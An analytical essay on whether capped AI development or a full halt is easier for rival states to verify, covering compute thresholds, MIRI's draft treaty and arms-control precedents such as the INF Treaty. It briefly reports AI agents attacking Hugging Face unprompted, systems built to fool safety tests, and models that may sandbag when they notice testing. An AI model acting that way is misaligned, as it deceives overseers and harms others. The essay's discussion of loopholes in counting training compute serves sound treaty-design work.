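# Verifying limits on AI development: is capped development or a full halt easier to inspect?

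## The restraints being compared and what inspectors must establish

Verification of limits on AI development is how states that have agreed to restrain advanced AI could check whether the others are keeping the agreement. Proposals for such agreements fall into two broad groups. Under capped development, companies keep building new AI systems but stay below an agreed ceiling on the scale or speed of the work, or on the capability or risk of the resulting systems. Under a halt, companies stop building the most advanced systems, and in the strictest version the owners of the computers also switch off their machines. Whether either restraint is wise, and whether governments would agree to it, are separate questions from how hard it would be to inspect.

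### How companies make a frontier model, and why inspectors look at chips

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. Nearly all frontier models are large neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a huge set of adjustable numbers called parameters, which developers set by training. In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts the next token (a fragment of text, about three quarters of an English word) trillions of times, and the training program adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions. In post-training, developers train the model further to add skills or change its behaviour. They often use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the program strengthens whatever led to a good score. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a question or write code, and it doesn't change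 the parameters.

All of this happens on specialised chips, such as the H100 from the American company Nvidia, which data centres wire together by the thousand. Chips differ in power, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. They measure the work itself in FLOP, single arithmetic operations, and a common rule of thumb for a training run is

total FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Training a model with one trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes about 9 × 10^25 FLOP, at roughly 6 FLOP per parameter per token. An H100 in a well-run training job performs about 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, so 100,000 of them would finish in about 26 days and 10,000 in about 260. Inference takes roughly 2 FLOP per parameter per token, so a thousand-token answer needs about 45 billion times less compute than the training did. With enough users, though, inference can keep as many chips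 busy as training does. Training can also include inference. In reinforcement learning, the model has to generate attempts before they can be graded, so much of post-training is inference.

Besides chips, developers need data, algorithms and skilled staff, but somebody can carry data and algorithms out of a building on a drive, and staff can change employers. Chips are physical objects, few companies can make the best ones, and 100,000 H100s draw more than 100 megawatts, including their servers and cooling. Governments already focus their controls on chips. Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced processor that Chinese buyers can get under an American export licence, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, and Washington has recently added restrictions on Chinese organisations that rent computing power in data centres abroad. Such rentals complicate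 inspection because the chips inside a country's borders are not the same set as the chips its companies use.

A bigger complication is that counting chips does not show what they are being used for. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion article in The New Indian Express, argues that a data centre training an AI model's successor looks, from outside, just like one answering questions about recipes. That may be slightly overstated, but it fairly describes what a satellite can see. An inspector inside the building with access to cables and logs could learn much more.

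### Why the question became practical in 2026

For some years, proposals to slow or stop AI came mostly from outside the companies building it. In July 2026, a swarm of AI agents built by OpenAI (models that act by themselves over many steps) attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. A public letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" followed at the end of the month, according to a transcript of ChinaTalk's podcast *ModelTalk*. In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, took up the phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for slowing down: the Hugging Face incident and recursive self-improvement, the growing use of AI to build the next generation of AI. He added that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". His plan starts with embedded evaluators, outsiders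 who work inside each company with an employee's access. It then moves to coordination among companies in democratic countries, and after that to coordination with authoritarian governments, where he names verification as a serious challenge.

For that last step, Amodei described a range of possible agreements, which the Associated Press summarised in the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. The most feasible is a ban on narrow and plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. The next is an agreement to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. A "speed limit" on AI that improves itself would be harder, and he compares it with the Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers. The hardest is "full pacing, or even 'pause'", under which governments would substantially limit the overall rate of development.

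Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, turned to domestic legislation and called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not get there first, that AI has great benefits and that people can build it safely. None of these reasons concerns inspection. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replied for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international deal is probably necessary. If he is right, rival states will have to verify each other's compliance, and a foreign government, unlike a national regulator, needs permission to send its officials into a company.

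The United States and China agreed to new talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). By 24 September they had held what Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, called their first AI dialogue. The next day, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the White House announced a channel for reporting incidents and a standing "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which Beijing calls the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments' official texts, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), describe exchanges of views on risks and benefits, with the next due in or by November, but neither text limits training or provides for inspectors.

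On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that President Trump's coming meeting with Xi in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After the leaders met on 19 November, Bessent reported that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). On the day of the meeting, however, Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation" of the technology (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). Press coverage up to early December leaves it unclear whether the November exchange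 was a separate session or part of the summit. A fourth Trump-Xi meeting of the year was then days away (The Korea Times, *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*, 2026). The dialogue is below the second rung of Amodei's ladder, since comparing test methods is less than a duty to test.

### The range of restraints

Arranged by how much they forbid, from the loosest to the strictest, the main options are these:

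1. A ceiling on risk or capability. Developers may train models of any size, provided that tests show the result stays below an agreed level of danger, for instance real help with building a biological weapon.
2. A speed limit on AI that improves AI. AI systems may help to build their successors, but only after a delay or at a bounded rate.
3. A ceiling on training size. Nobody may carry out a training run above a fixed number of FLOP, the training threshold, while smaller runs continue.
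4. A training halt. Nobody trains new frontier models, though people go on using the existing ones.
5. A training halt with research restrictions. The parties also ban or limit work that improves AI algorithms, because a better algorithm gets the same capability out of fewer FLOP.
6. A full shutdown. Owners switch off, seal or dismantle the chips that could train frontier models, which ends use as well as training on those chips.

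The first three belong to capped development and the last three to the halt family. They are ordered only by strictness, and inspection does not necessarily get steadily harder or easier along that order. Amodei's ladder is ordered by political difficulty, with the speed limit below the pause because states would give up less by accepting it. The New Indian Express article points out that a satellite can count missiles, but nobody can measure a rate of self-improvement from anywhere, so the speed limit might be harder to check than the pause even though it is easier to agree on.

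Part of this objection does not apply to some speed limits. Citing Reuters, Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may work on improving the next one, and that Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days. An inspector can check the start and end dates of a wait without measuring any rate. But both dates are in the company's own records, and the company decides when to consider a model finished.

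The two families also overlap. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to prevent the creation of superintelligent AI for now, has drafted an international agreement that most people would describe as a halt, but it permits training runs below a low threshold. In form, the agreement is a ceiling on training size with added research restrictions, and inspectors would have to measure permitted runs much as they would under a looser cap. Conversely, if states set a training threshold below the size of the last generation of frontier models, they have halted training at the frontier even if they call it a cap, unless better algorithms or heavy post-training can make up the difference.

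A restraint can also change family over time. Anthropic is delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh. That is a short halt within a policy whose author rejects pausing. Lifland wants the reverse sequence on a larger scale: pause AI research and development as soon as possible, use the time to negotiate an international slowdown, and resume as slowly as possible only if the negotiation fails. Inspectors sent to confirm that training had stopped might have to confirm a year later that it was proceeding at the permitted speed, which requires different instruments.

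### Whether declarations are correct and complete

Under most of these restraints, a state would first declare where its AI chips are, how many there are and what they are being used for. Inspectors would then need to establish that the declaration is correct, meaning that the declared things are as the state describes them, and complete, meaning that the state has left nothing out. Nuclear inspectors check declarations for the same two things.

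Suppose a state declares 600,000 H100-equivalents at 40 sites and says that all of them are running existing models. To test whether the declaration is correct, inspectors visit those sites, count the chips and look for signs of training. This may be difficult technically, but they know where to look. They must also test whether the declaration is complete, meaning that there is no undeclared forty-first site. Inspecting the declared sites won't settle that, however carefully it is done, so they need other evidence, such as chip makers' sales records, electricity use, satellite images, intelligence or whistleblowers.

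If the state in this example hid 10,000 chips, it would leave out less than 2 per cent of its stock, yet those chips could complete the 9 × 10^25 FLOP run described earlier in under nine months. A stricter restraint probably makes correctness easier to establish, because a sealed chip should be doing nothing and inspectors need not work out which of its activities the agreement allows. By itself, though, a stricter restraint does little to help inspectors find the hidden chips. The comparison between a cap and a halt therefore depends largely on how much weight one gives to making correctness easier to establish and how much to the remaining difficulty of finding hidden chips.

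### Three tests for comparing restraints

One can compare the options on equal terms by asking, for each, what counts as a violation, what evidence inspectors can gather, and how much must stay visible to them.

Inspectors from rival states must be able to recognise the same violations. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argues on ChinaTalk that nobody can measure the frontier. If he is right, there is no agreed way to tell whether someone has broken a rule against advancing it too fast. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI also lacks agreed standards. TechRadar notes that the two governments still have to decide which operations count as major military actions and how much human participation would be enough.

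Even a clear definition is of little use if a breach leaves no evidence that outsiders can examine. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance with the Shenzhen understanding, and it is not obvious how anyone could, since the evidence would lie inside military command systems. AI development offers inspectors more sources of evidence, including chips, power lines, network traffic, company records and employees. Some of that evidence also exposes trade secrets or military work, so a state may refuse access for reasons unrelated to cheating.

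The last test is coverage, and a first estimate comes from the number of chips a violation would require. One H100 at the rate assumed above performs about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP in a year, so a violator would need about 7,000 chips to finish a 9 × 10^25 FLOP run in that time. Inspectors can cover this risk if they can account for every group of chips that size. If the parties lower the threshold a hundredfold, a violator would need only about 70 chips to exceed it within a year, and these fit in an ordinary server room.

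## Writing a rule whose violation can be recognised

Inspectors from rival states can study the same evidence and disagree about whether it shows a violation. How often they disagree will depend largely on how the rule is worded. For each restraint, the table lists the observation that would come closest to proving a breach by itself, and what inspectors would still have to judge.

| Restraint | Observation that would prove a breach | What inspectors must still judge |
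|---|---|---|
| Risk ceiling | An assessment that puts a model's risk above the agreed level | Nearly everything: how likely the harm is, how bad, and which safeguards count |
| Capability ceiling | A test in which a model does the forbidden thing | Which tests to use, and what it means if the model fails them |
| Speed limit | A new model working on its successor before the waiting period ends | When the new model was finished |
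| Training threshold | A training run with more FLOP than the limit | Which operations belong to the run |
| Training halt | A new frontier model in training | What "frontier" means, which usually brings back a threshold |
| Research restriction | Somebody working on a banned topic | Whether the work falls under the topic |
| Full shutdown | A covered chip that is switched on | Which chips the rule covers |

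On the whole, stricter rules leave less to judge. Research restrictions are the exception, and MIRI's proposed halt includes them.

### The argument that stopping is easier

In *Stopping AI is easier than Regulating it* (2026), the AI researcher David Krueger argues for the strict end of this range. He uses "stopping" to mean something close to a full shutdown, with a treaty that would dismantle the supply chain for AI chips. He claims that this would reduce AI's risks to an acceptable level more easily than other kinds of regulation. His comparison covers technical obstacles and incentives to cheat, but not politics.

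He begins with an agreement that lets AI development continue in some authorised directions. Inspectors must then be confident that no significant share of the world's computing power is going to anything else. They learn very little from finding a busy data centre, because data centres would be busy under the agreement anyway, and a lawful project can conceal an unlawful one that uses the same chips, buildings and staff. If the agreement allowed no such data centres, finding one would be enough to show a violation.

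The parties need a list of authorised computations. The simplest is a fixed list, under which people may run existing models but not train them further. Krueger regards this as a form of stopping. For development to continue, the parties have to keep agreeing on new kinds of work to add to the list. They could list forbidden computations instead, but then anything the drafters failed to foresee is legal until they add it.

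The parties need standards to decide what belongs on the list, and Krueger sees several ways an agreement could fail at this step. No existing set of tests can show that a system won't "go rogue". A developer can design a system to fool particular tests, so each government has a reason to press for tests that favour its own systems. Requiring both sides' tests might not help, since fooling the other side's tests may be easier than writing tests that nobody can fool. Washington and Beijing may also mean different things by "safe". Talks can stall on any of these questions. If the parties do sign, an accused state can still claim that the inspectors judged wrongly.

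Krueger concedes that existing models can drive AI progress even if nobody trains them again, for instance by automating research into better tools and better ways of using AI. He compares this to giving a person new tools and instruction manuals without teaching them any new concepts. The parties could restrict which requests people may put to a model, but a user can probably split a forbidden task into permitted pieces, and hiding this may be easier than detecting it. A training halt leaves the models in use, so this kind of progress could continue. His argument therefore supports a full shutdown much better than it supports a training halt, although people would ordinarily call both "stopping AI".

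The gap is more serious the more current models can contribute to AI research. MIRI's researchers judged that, as of August 2025, existing systems did not obviously seem capable enough to advance the creation of superintelligence by inference alone. That judgement is becoming dated, and Anthropic's 14-day wait before a new model may work on its successor suggests that models contribute at least something.

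Some of the replies to Krueger don't address whether violations can be recognised, but one does. A commenter on the essay argues that mandatory safety testing keeps development in the hands of visible commercial companies, while a pause would leave it to rogue actors and secret projects. A lawful route does give companies less reason to hide, but it does little about a government that wants a system above the ceiling, and it doesn't help inspectors recognise such a system. The same commenter wants independent reviewers to assess safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. The commenter says a few tests can't support high confidence because models may notice they are being tested and may underperform on purpose. The commenter gives no data on how common either behaviour is, but if the claim is right, reviewers have to weigh a long argument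 instead of reading off a score. Reviewers from rival states could easily reach opposite conclusions, so this reply supports Krueger's point about judgement.

Ron Bodkin makes a better objection in a comment on *Treaties, regulations, and research can be complements* (2026), a reply to Krueger by the policy researcher David Manheim. Bodkin points out that a halt has unclear boundaries too. MIRI would leave groups of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored, and he sees nothing in its proposal that would catch training spread over many such groups. He also asks where a ban on capability research would draw the line between hardware advances, general improvements to algorithms and computational neuroscience. The first complaint is mainly about detection, since MIRI's definitions do forbid small groups of chips that work together over a network. The second is about the rule itself, and it seems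 right to judge a halt by its vaguest clause as well as its clearest one.

Manheim largely agrees with Krueger but thinks it is a mistake to set treaties against regulation, because they address different risks with overlapping tools. He adds that technical research can supply measurements and definitions for both. Krueger replied that he hadn't meant to set them against each other, and that stopping is probably a precondition for any regulation that would slow AI significantly. If Manheim is right about research, better measurement could eventually make rules for continued development nearly as clear as a prohibition. For now, the clearest thresholds available are counts of chips and FLOP.

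### MIRI's thresholds

The most fully drafted rule of this kind is in Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which MIRI published in November 2025. It sorts training runs by size:

- Above 10^24 FLOP, nobody may carry out the run.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer must report the run in advance, and inspectors must approve it and may monitor it.
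- Below 10^22 FLOP, developers need no approval and report nothing.

A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to post-training. The draft counts any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training, so nobody could use more than that much compute to improve an old frontier model. Scher and colleagues kept the main thresholds in the version for a 2026 conference.

The definitions make violations much easier to recognise. A training run is "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters" through learning or search. This includes fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data), reinforcement learning, and large automated searches for good training settings if those searches update the parameters. Under another clause, if a developer exceeds the limits without authorisation, the parties are to assume that the aim was superintelligence, so inspectors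 do not have to prove intent.

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They therefore limit how much computation goes into a model, measured in FLOP, because the number of operations is relatively easy to define and measure. Nobody knows where danger begins, and a limit set too high could be disastrous. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that the limit of 10^24 is low because of this uncertainty. The low limit also leaves some margin in case algorithms improve.

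The lower threshold, 10^22 FLOP, was chosen for more practical reasons. Sixteen H100s running efficiently with 8-bit numbers would take about a week to reach it, so hobbyists are unlikely to cross it by accident. The same chips would need about two years to reach 10^24. Models trained with around 10^22 FLOP have so far seemed harmless, and inspectors could monitor the range above that to see whether algorithms were improving despite the agreement.

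Many existing models are above the upper line. Scher and colleagues estimate about 3 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3, 4 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. They count between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 by the middle of 2025. Developers have published the weights (the parameter values) of many of these, so a ban on using them would be hopeless to enforce, and the draft forbids only large modifications. To prove a violation, an inspector who finds a model above the line must therefore also use dates and records to show that somebody trained it after the agreement came into force.

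Numerical limits have precedents in arms control, such as the 150-kiloton limit that the United States and the Soviet Union put on underground nuclear tests in 1974. They are recent in AI law. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024), President Biden's executive order of October 2023 introduced the first one in force. President Trump later revoked the order. The European Union's AI Act also uses a FLOP threshold. But crossing these thresholds brought duties such as reporting, and a developer has far more reason to dispute the FLOP count when the penalty is losing the model.

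A few parts of MIRI's rule are less clear-cut. Its technical body may authorise exceptions for work such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, some of them above 10^24 FLOP. Monitored runs may use only techniques from an approved list, which the same body maintains. The draft also bans research that would "materially advance" the world towards superintelligence, and two governments could disagree at length over what counts as "materially". Krueger's objections to lists and standards apply to all of these. A government accused of exceeding 10^24 FLOP would have less to dispute, provided both sides count FLOP the same way.

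### Counting the operations

The training compute of an ordinary model is simple to calculate with the earlier formula, 6 × parameters × training tokens. A model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which breaches MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP by a factor of more than six. A model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, takes 9.6 × 10^23 FLOP, which is legal if the inspectors approve the run. With 21 trillion tokens it would take just over 10^24 FLOP and be illegal. Inspectors can read the number of parameters from the model's files and check the number of tokens against the training data and logs, without having to judge what the model can do.

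The formula is an approximation, though, and a treaty would have to specify which parameters to count. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses about 37 billion for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP with the smaller parameter count and 6 × 10^25 with the larger. The smaller count is the right one because the unused parameters do no arithmetic. The treaty would also have to specify how to count operations on shorter numbers, which chips perform faster. MIRI's draft uses either the equivalent in 16-bit operations or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher.

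Drafters would have more trouble deciding where a run begins and ends. Suppose a developer completes 9 × 10^23 FLOP of training, waits a month and resumes from the saved weights for another 9 × 10^23. If this counts as one run, it exceeds the 10^24 limit. If it counts as two, the second is post-training and exceeds the 10^23 limit, so the developer breaches MIRI's draft either way. But twelve post-training runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP each would stay below the limit while adding up to 1.08 × 10^24, and the articles that define and apply the thresholds contain no rule for adding them together. Inspectors would know about the series in advance, since each run needs approval, and could refuse it, but only at their discretion, because it would not breach the thresholds.

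The post-training limit is also ambiguous. Its definition covers any training run after a model's pretraining and gives old models as an example, but the accompanying notes say the limit is meant for models that predate the agreement. If a developer lawfully pretrained a new model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP and then improved it with 2 × 10^23 FLOP of reinforcement learning, this would violate the limit as defined, but probably not as the notes describe it. Negotiators could fix the wording quickly, but the example shows how easily a rule with a clear number can be read in two ways.

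In reinforcement learning, it is also unclear whether the model's own attempts count toward the limit. Suppose a 70-billion-parameter model writes a trillion tokens of attempted solutions. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, this takes 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP. The developer then trains the model on the best tenth, which takes another 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP. If only the training counts, the developer has used less than half of the 10^23 FLOP allowance, but if the attempts count too, the total is 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which breaks the rule. MIRI's phrase "process that optimizes" parameters arguably includes the attempts, but a developer could reply that writing them was inference, which the agreement permits.

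Distillation stretches the count much further. In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", often by training on text that the teacher has written. Let the 70-billion-parameter model above be the teacher, and let it write 2 trillion tokens for a student with 8 billion parameters. There are at least three defensible totals:

- 9.6 × 10^22 FLOP, for training the student;
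- 3.8 × 10^23, if the teacher's writing counts as well;
- 6.7 × 10^24, if the teacher's own training counts too.

Only the last of these exceeds 10^24 FLOP. The teacher may be an old model that anyone can lawfully run, and the student could then gain some of the abilities of a model that nobody may now train. The draft's definitions and training article don't mention distillation. Inspectors could still stop this run, because it falls in the monitored band and they would see its data beforehand. If the student trained on only 200 billion tokens, its own training would take 9.6 × 10^21 FLOP, and the developer wouldn't have to report it unless the teacher's share of the compute counted.

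Synthetic data, meaning training text that a model has written or rewritten, poses a similar problem. A developer can use computation to improve the data instead of for training, and a rule that counts only training would not cover it. The rule could count all computation that contributed to the final weights, but inspectors would then need the history of every dataset. Much text on the web already comes from models, usually without a label, so for some datasets nobody could reconstruct that history.

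These counting problems arise as much under a generous cap as under MIRI's halt, because both rules set a numerical threshold. A halt with a threshold of zero would avoid them, but it would also ban training small models such as spam filters. The counting method matters less for runs far from the threshold. The run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP described earlier would violate MIRI's limit however it was counted, and most disputes would concern runs within about a factor of ten of the limit. Distillation is the exception, because its possible totals differ by a factor of 70.

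Even a full shutdown needs a definition, because inspectors have to know which chips must be off. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that there is no sharp boundary between AI chips and other advanced chips, so they set a threshold of 16 H100-equivalents on the total computing power of a group of chips. This also requires a rule for which chips belong to the same group, but chips are easier to count than computing operations that finished months ago.

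### Ceilings on capability and risk

A capability ceiling targets the dangerous abilities that people worry about. The *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, defines capability thresholds as specific abilities that may pose unacceptable risk unless developers take countermeasures. Its example is a system that can give clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen.

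If a model does this in front of inspectors from both sides, the breach is fairly plain, though experts may still have to agree that the instructions would work. Failing the test hardly shows that a model is under the ceiling, because the testers may have asked in the wrong way or lacked the right tools, or the developer may have trained the model to fail. A state that wanted to cheat would only need to make its model perform badly during inspections. With a FLOP limit, it would have to falsify records of weeks of physical activity, which inspectors could compare with the chips and the electricity.

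Testers also can't examine a model before it exists, so the first proof of a breach may be a finished model that somebody can copy or steal. And some dangers have no test yet, which is why Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, reject capability tests as the main trigger for a pause and prefer FLOP as an indirect but objective measure. Their paper sets out to design a "pause button", so they are hardly neutral, but the point about unknown dangers doesn't depend on wanting a pause.

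MIRI's own ratings are consistent with this. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) graded how ready measures are for use. They gave "High" to defining compute thresholds, meaning that no technological hurdles remain, and "Medium" to defining capability thresholds, which they think still needs significant effort. Defining and prohibiting dangerous research also got "Medium". By these grades, the research ban in a halt is about as far from ready as the capability ceiling in a cap. They call the grades preliminary best estimates, so I would not rely on small differences between them.

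A risk ceiling limits the harm that might result from a model's abilities. Other industries already use such ceilings. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, reports that the US aviation regulator requires failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Regulators can work with this figure because aircraft have a long flight record and engineers know how their parts fail. The Frontier Model Forum notes that frontier AI has no comparable record, that it may fail in new ways, and that its effects on society are hard to model. Suppose the agreed ceiling is a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe per year, and one side's assessors estimate 1 in 5,000 for a model while the other side's estimate 1 in 200. The two teams could both be honest, and further visits to the data centre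 would not resolve their disagreement.

Governments have so far agreed on risk only in general terms. In the Seoul Ministerial Statement of 2024, which CFG's *AI risk thresholds* quotes, the signatories accepted a role in identifying the thresholds at which AI risks "would be severe without appropriate mitigations". This wording is reasonable as a statement of purpose, but as a treaty limit it would leave inspectors to decide which risks are severe and which mitigations are appropriate. Even a rule that looks more exact, such as a requirement to spend a fixed share of computing power on safety, would need someone to decide what counts as safety work.

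Capability tests may be more useful for setting a limit than for proving that someone has broken it. In the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), the 166 participants leaned towards using several kinds of threshold and generally agreed that each should serve a specific purpose, though it remained unclear which thresholds would be appropriate. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest using FLOP to decide whether a run is legal, and having a panel lower the limit when tests show that models are reaching the same performance with less computation. Panel members could still disagree, and a state might resist a lower limit that hurt its own companies. But these disputes would be about future runs, and inspectors could still check current runs against the existing FLOP limit.

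## What arms control shows about bans and numerical limits

The claim that a ban is easier to verify than a numerical limit is much older than the debate about AI, and several arms control treaties can be used to test it. The best case is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, because its negotiators considered a limit and then a ban on the same missiles within one year.

### The INF Treaty: from 100 warheads to none

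The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty grew out of Western alarm at the Soviet SS-20, a mobile missile with three nuclear warheads that could reach most of Europe and Asia. In March 1987 the United States proposed limiting each side to 100 warheads (Bohlen, Burns and colleagues, 2012, *The Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces*). In July the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, offered to give up the missiles altogether. In September Reagan announced a new draft that would eliminate the whole class of missiles (Reagan, 1987, *Statement on the Proposed Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*). The final treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

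Maynard Glitman, the chief American negotiator of the INF Treaty, explained in an oral history why a ban was easier to inspect than a limit (ADST, *The INF Treaty, Part II*, 2016). If each side could keep 100 missiles, anyone who saw one would have to make sure it wasn't the 101st. His team had worked out technical ways to do this, but no longer needed them when the limit became zero, because "if you see one, it's a violation". He also expected a ban to require fewer inspections. Gottemoeller (2007), in *Looking Back*, agrees that a total global ban made the treaty easier to verify. She later led the American negotiating team for New START, which set numerical limits.

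Some people who used this argument had other reasons for wanting zero. Edward Rowny, another American arms negotiator, told the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers in an oral history that Japan and China pressed Moscow to accept a global ban, partly on the grounds that zero was easier to verify. SS-20s could also hit Japanese and Chinese cities, a reason the two countries did not stress. Glitman was describing a treaty he had negotiated. The work inspectors actually had to do is better evidence than these statements.

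Verifying the INF Treaty took a great deal of work because about 2,700 missiles already existed. Harahan's official history, *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (1993), records that ten-person American teams could visit 130 sites in the Soviet Union, East Germany and Czechoslovakia, while Soviet teams could visit 31 American sites. Together, the two sides could carry out more than 340 inspections in the first full year. The United States expected to need up to 400 staff and more than $120 million a year. By June 1991 it had destroyed 846 missiles and the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846.

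For those three years the treaty worked as a shrinking limit. Each side listed where its missiles were, so that a sighting could reveal a violation even before the limit reached zero. The White House's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message* (1988) explains that an intermediate-range missile had to be in a listed deployment area, at a listed support facility, or in transit between such places for no more than 25 days. A missile anywhere else was a violation, however many the owner could still lawfully have. For short-notice visits, inspectors named the site only after arriving in the country. The host then had one hour to stop removing missiles from the site and nine hours to get the inspectors there.

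Negotiators of an AI agreement could copy this rule under a cap as easily as under a halt. If every large group of AI chips had to be at a declared site, finding one elsewhere would prove a violation, even if the agreement allowed training at the declared sites. Krueger's point about busy data centres therefore applies much more to declared sites than to hidden ones.

### Why inspectors stayed at Votkinsk

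The ban did not cover longer-range missiles, including the Soviet Union's intercontinental SS-25. The SS-25's first stage, the section that lifts the missile off the ground, looked similar to that of the banned SS-20, and a plant at Votkinsk had assembled both missiles. Bohlen and colleagues call the two stages "de facto identical". The Soviet side disclosed the problem only in the final weeks of negotiation, and without a solution the treaty would have failed.

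The treaty therefore let the Soviet Union build a missile with only one such look-alike stage, and let the United States monitor the factory at Votkinsk. Up to 30 American inspectors could live there and watch the gate and perimeter day and night. The Soviet Union demanded equal treatment, so its inspectors monitored a rocket plant at Magna, Utah, although nothing there posed a comparable problem. INF monitoring at Votkinsk lasted until 2001, ten years after the last banned missile was eliminated, and American inspectors stayed until 2009 under a different treaty.

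Permitting one missile, the SS-25, also created a risk that the Soviet army would hide SS-20s among its SS-25s, whose bases were closed to inspectors. To address this, according to an official history in the archive of the Federation of American Scientists, the American side could ask up to six times a year to see the missiles at a base. Within six hours, the Soviet side had to open the shelter roofs, bring the missiles and launchers outside, and leave them in view of satellites for up to six hours.

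The INF Treaty's ban had no end date, but the right to inspect expired after 13 years. From 2014 the US State Department reported that Russia was violating the treaty, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. Russia denied it and said the disputed cruise missile flew less than 500 kilometres. RUSI's *The Role of Verification in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Dispute* points out that the treaty no longer provided for inspections that might have helped resolve the dispute. The treaty ended in August 2019, according to the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019).

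Glitman's test failed here because the two governments disagreed about whether the missile was banned. An observer cannot see a parked missile's range, and missiles of the same range were lawful if they were launched from ships or aircraft. The original negotiators had faced the same problem with the Soviet SS-23, which Moscow had long insisted could not fly 500 kilometres. They solved it by naming the SS-23 in the treaty, so nobody needed to measure its range. An AI agreement could likewise name the chip models it covers and keep a performance threshold for new ones.

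### Nuclear tests: measuring a yield or detecting any explosion

In nuclear testing, the numerical limit came first. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in July 1974, capped underground tests at 150 kilotons. *Seismic methods for verifying test ban treaties* describes the three steps seismologists used to monitor it from abroad: detecting an event, identifying it as an explosion and estimating its yield. At 150 kilotons the first two steps were easy, but the third was "remarkably contentious".

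The trouble came from converting seismic magnitude into kilotons. Magnitude rises by roughly 0.75 for every tenfold increase in yield, so an error of 0.3 in magnitude changes the estimated yield by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5. American seismologists had calibrated their formulas mostly in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs more of the signal than the colder rock beneath the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. An explosion in Kazakhstan therefore looked larger than the same explosion in Nevada.

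The Reagan administration reported likely Soviet violations of the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, replied that the accusations were wrong because they relied on estimates that did not properly account for geology. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment sided with them in 1988, finding in *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* that the record was consistent with Soviet compliance. Part of the difficulty was that the largest Soviet tests clustered close to the limit. A state has good reason to go right up to a numerical limit, where even a modest measurement error can make a compliant state appear to violate it.

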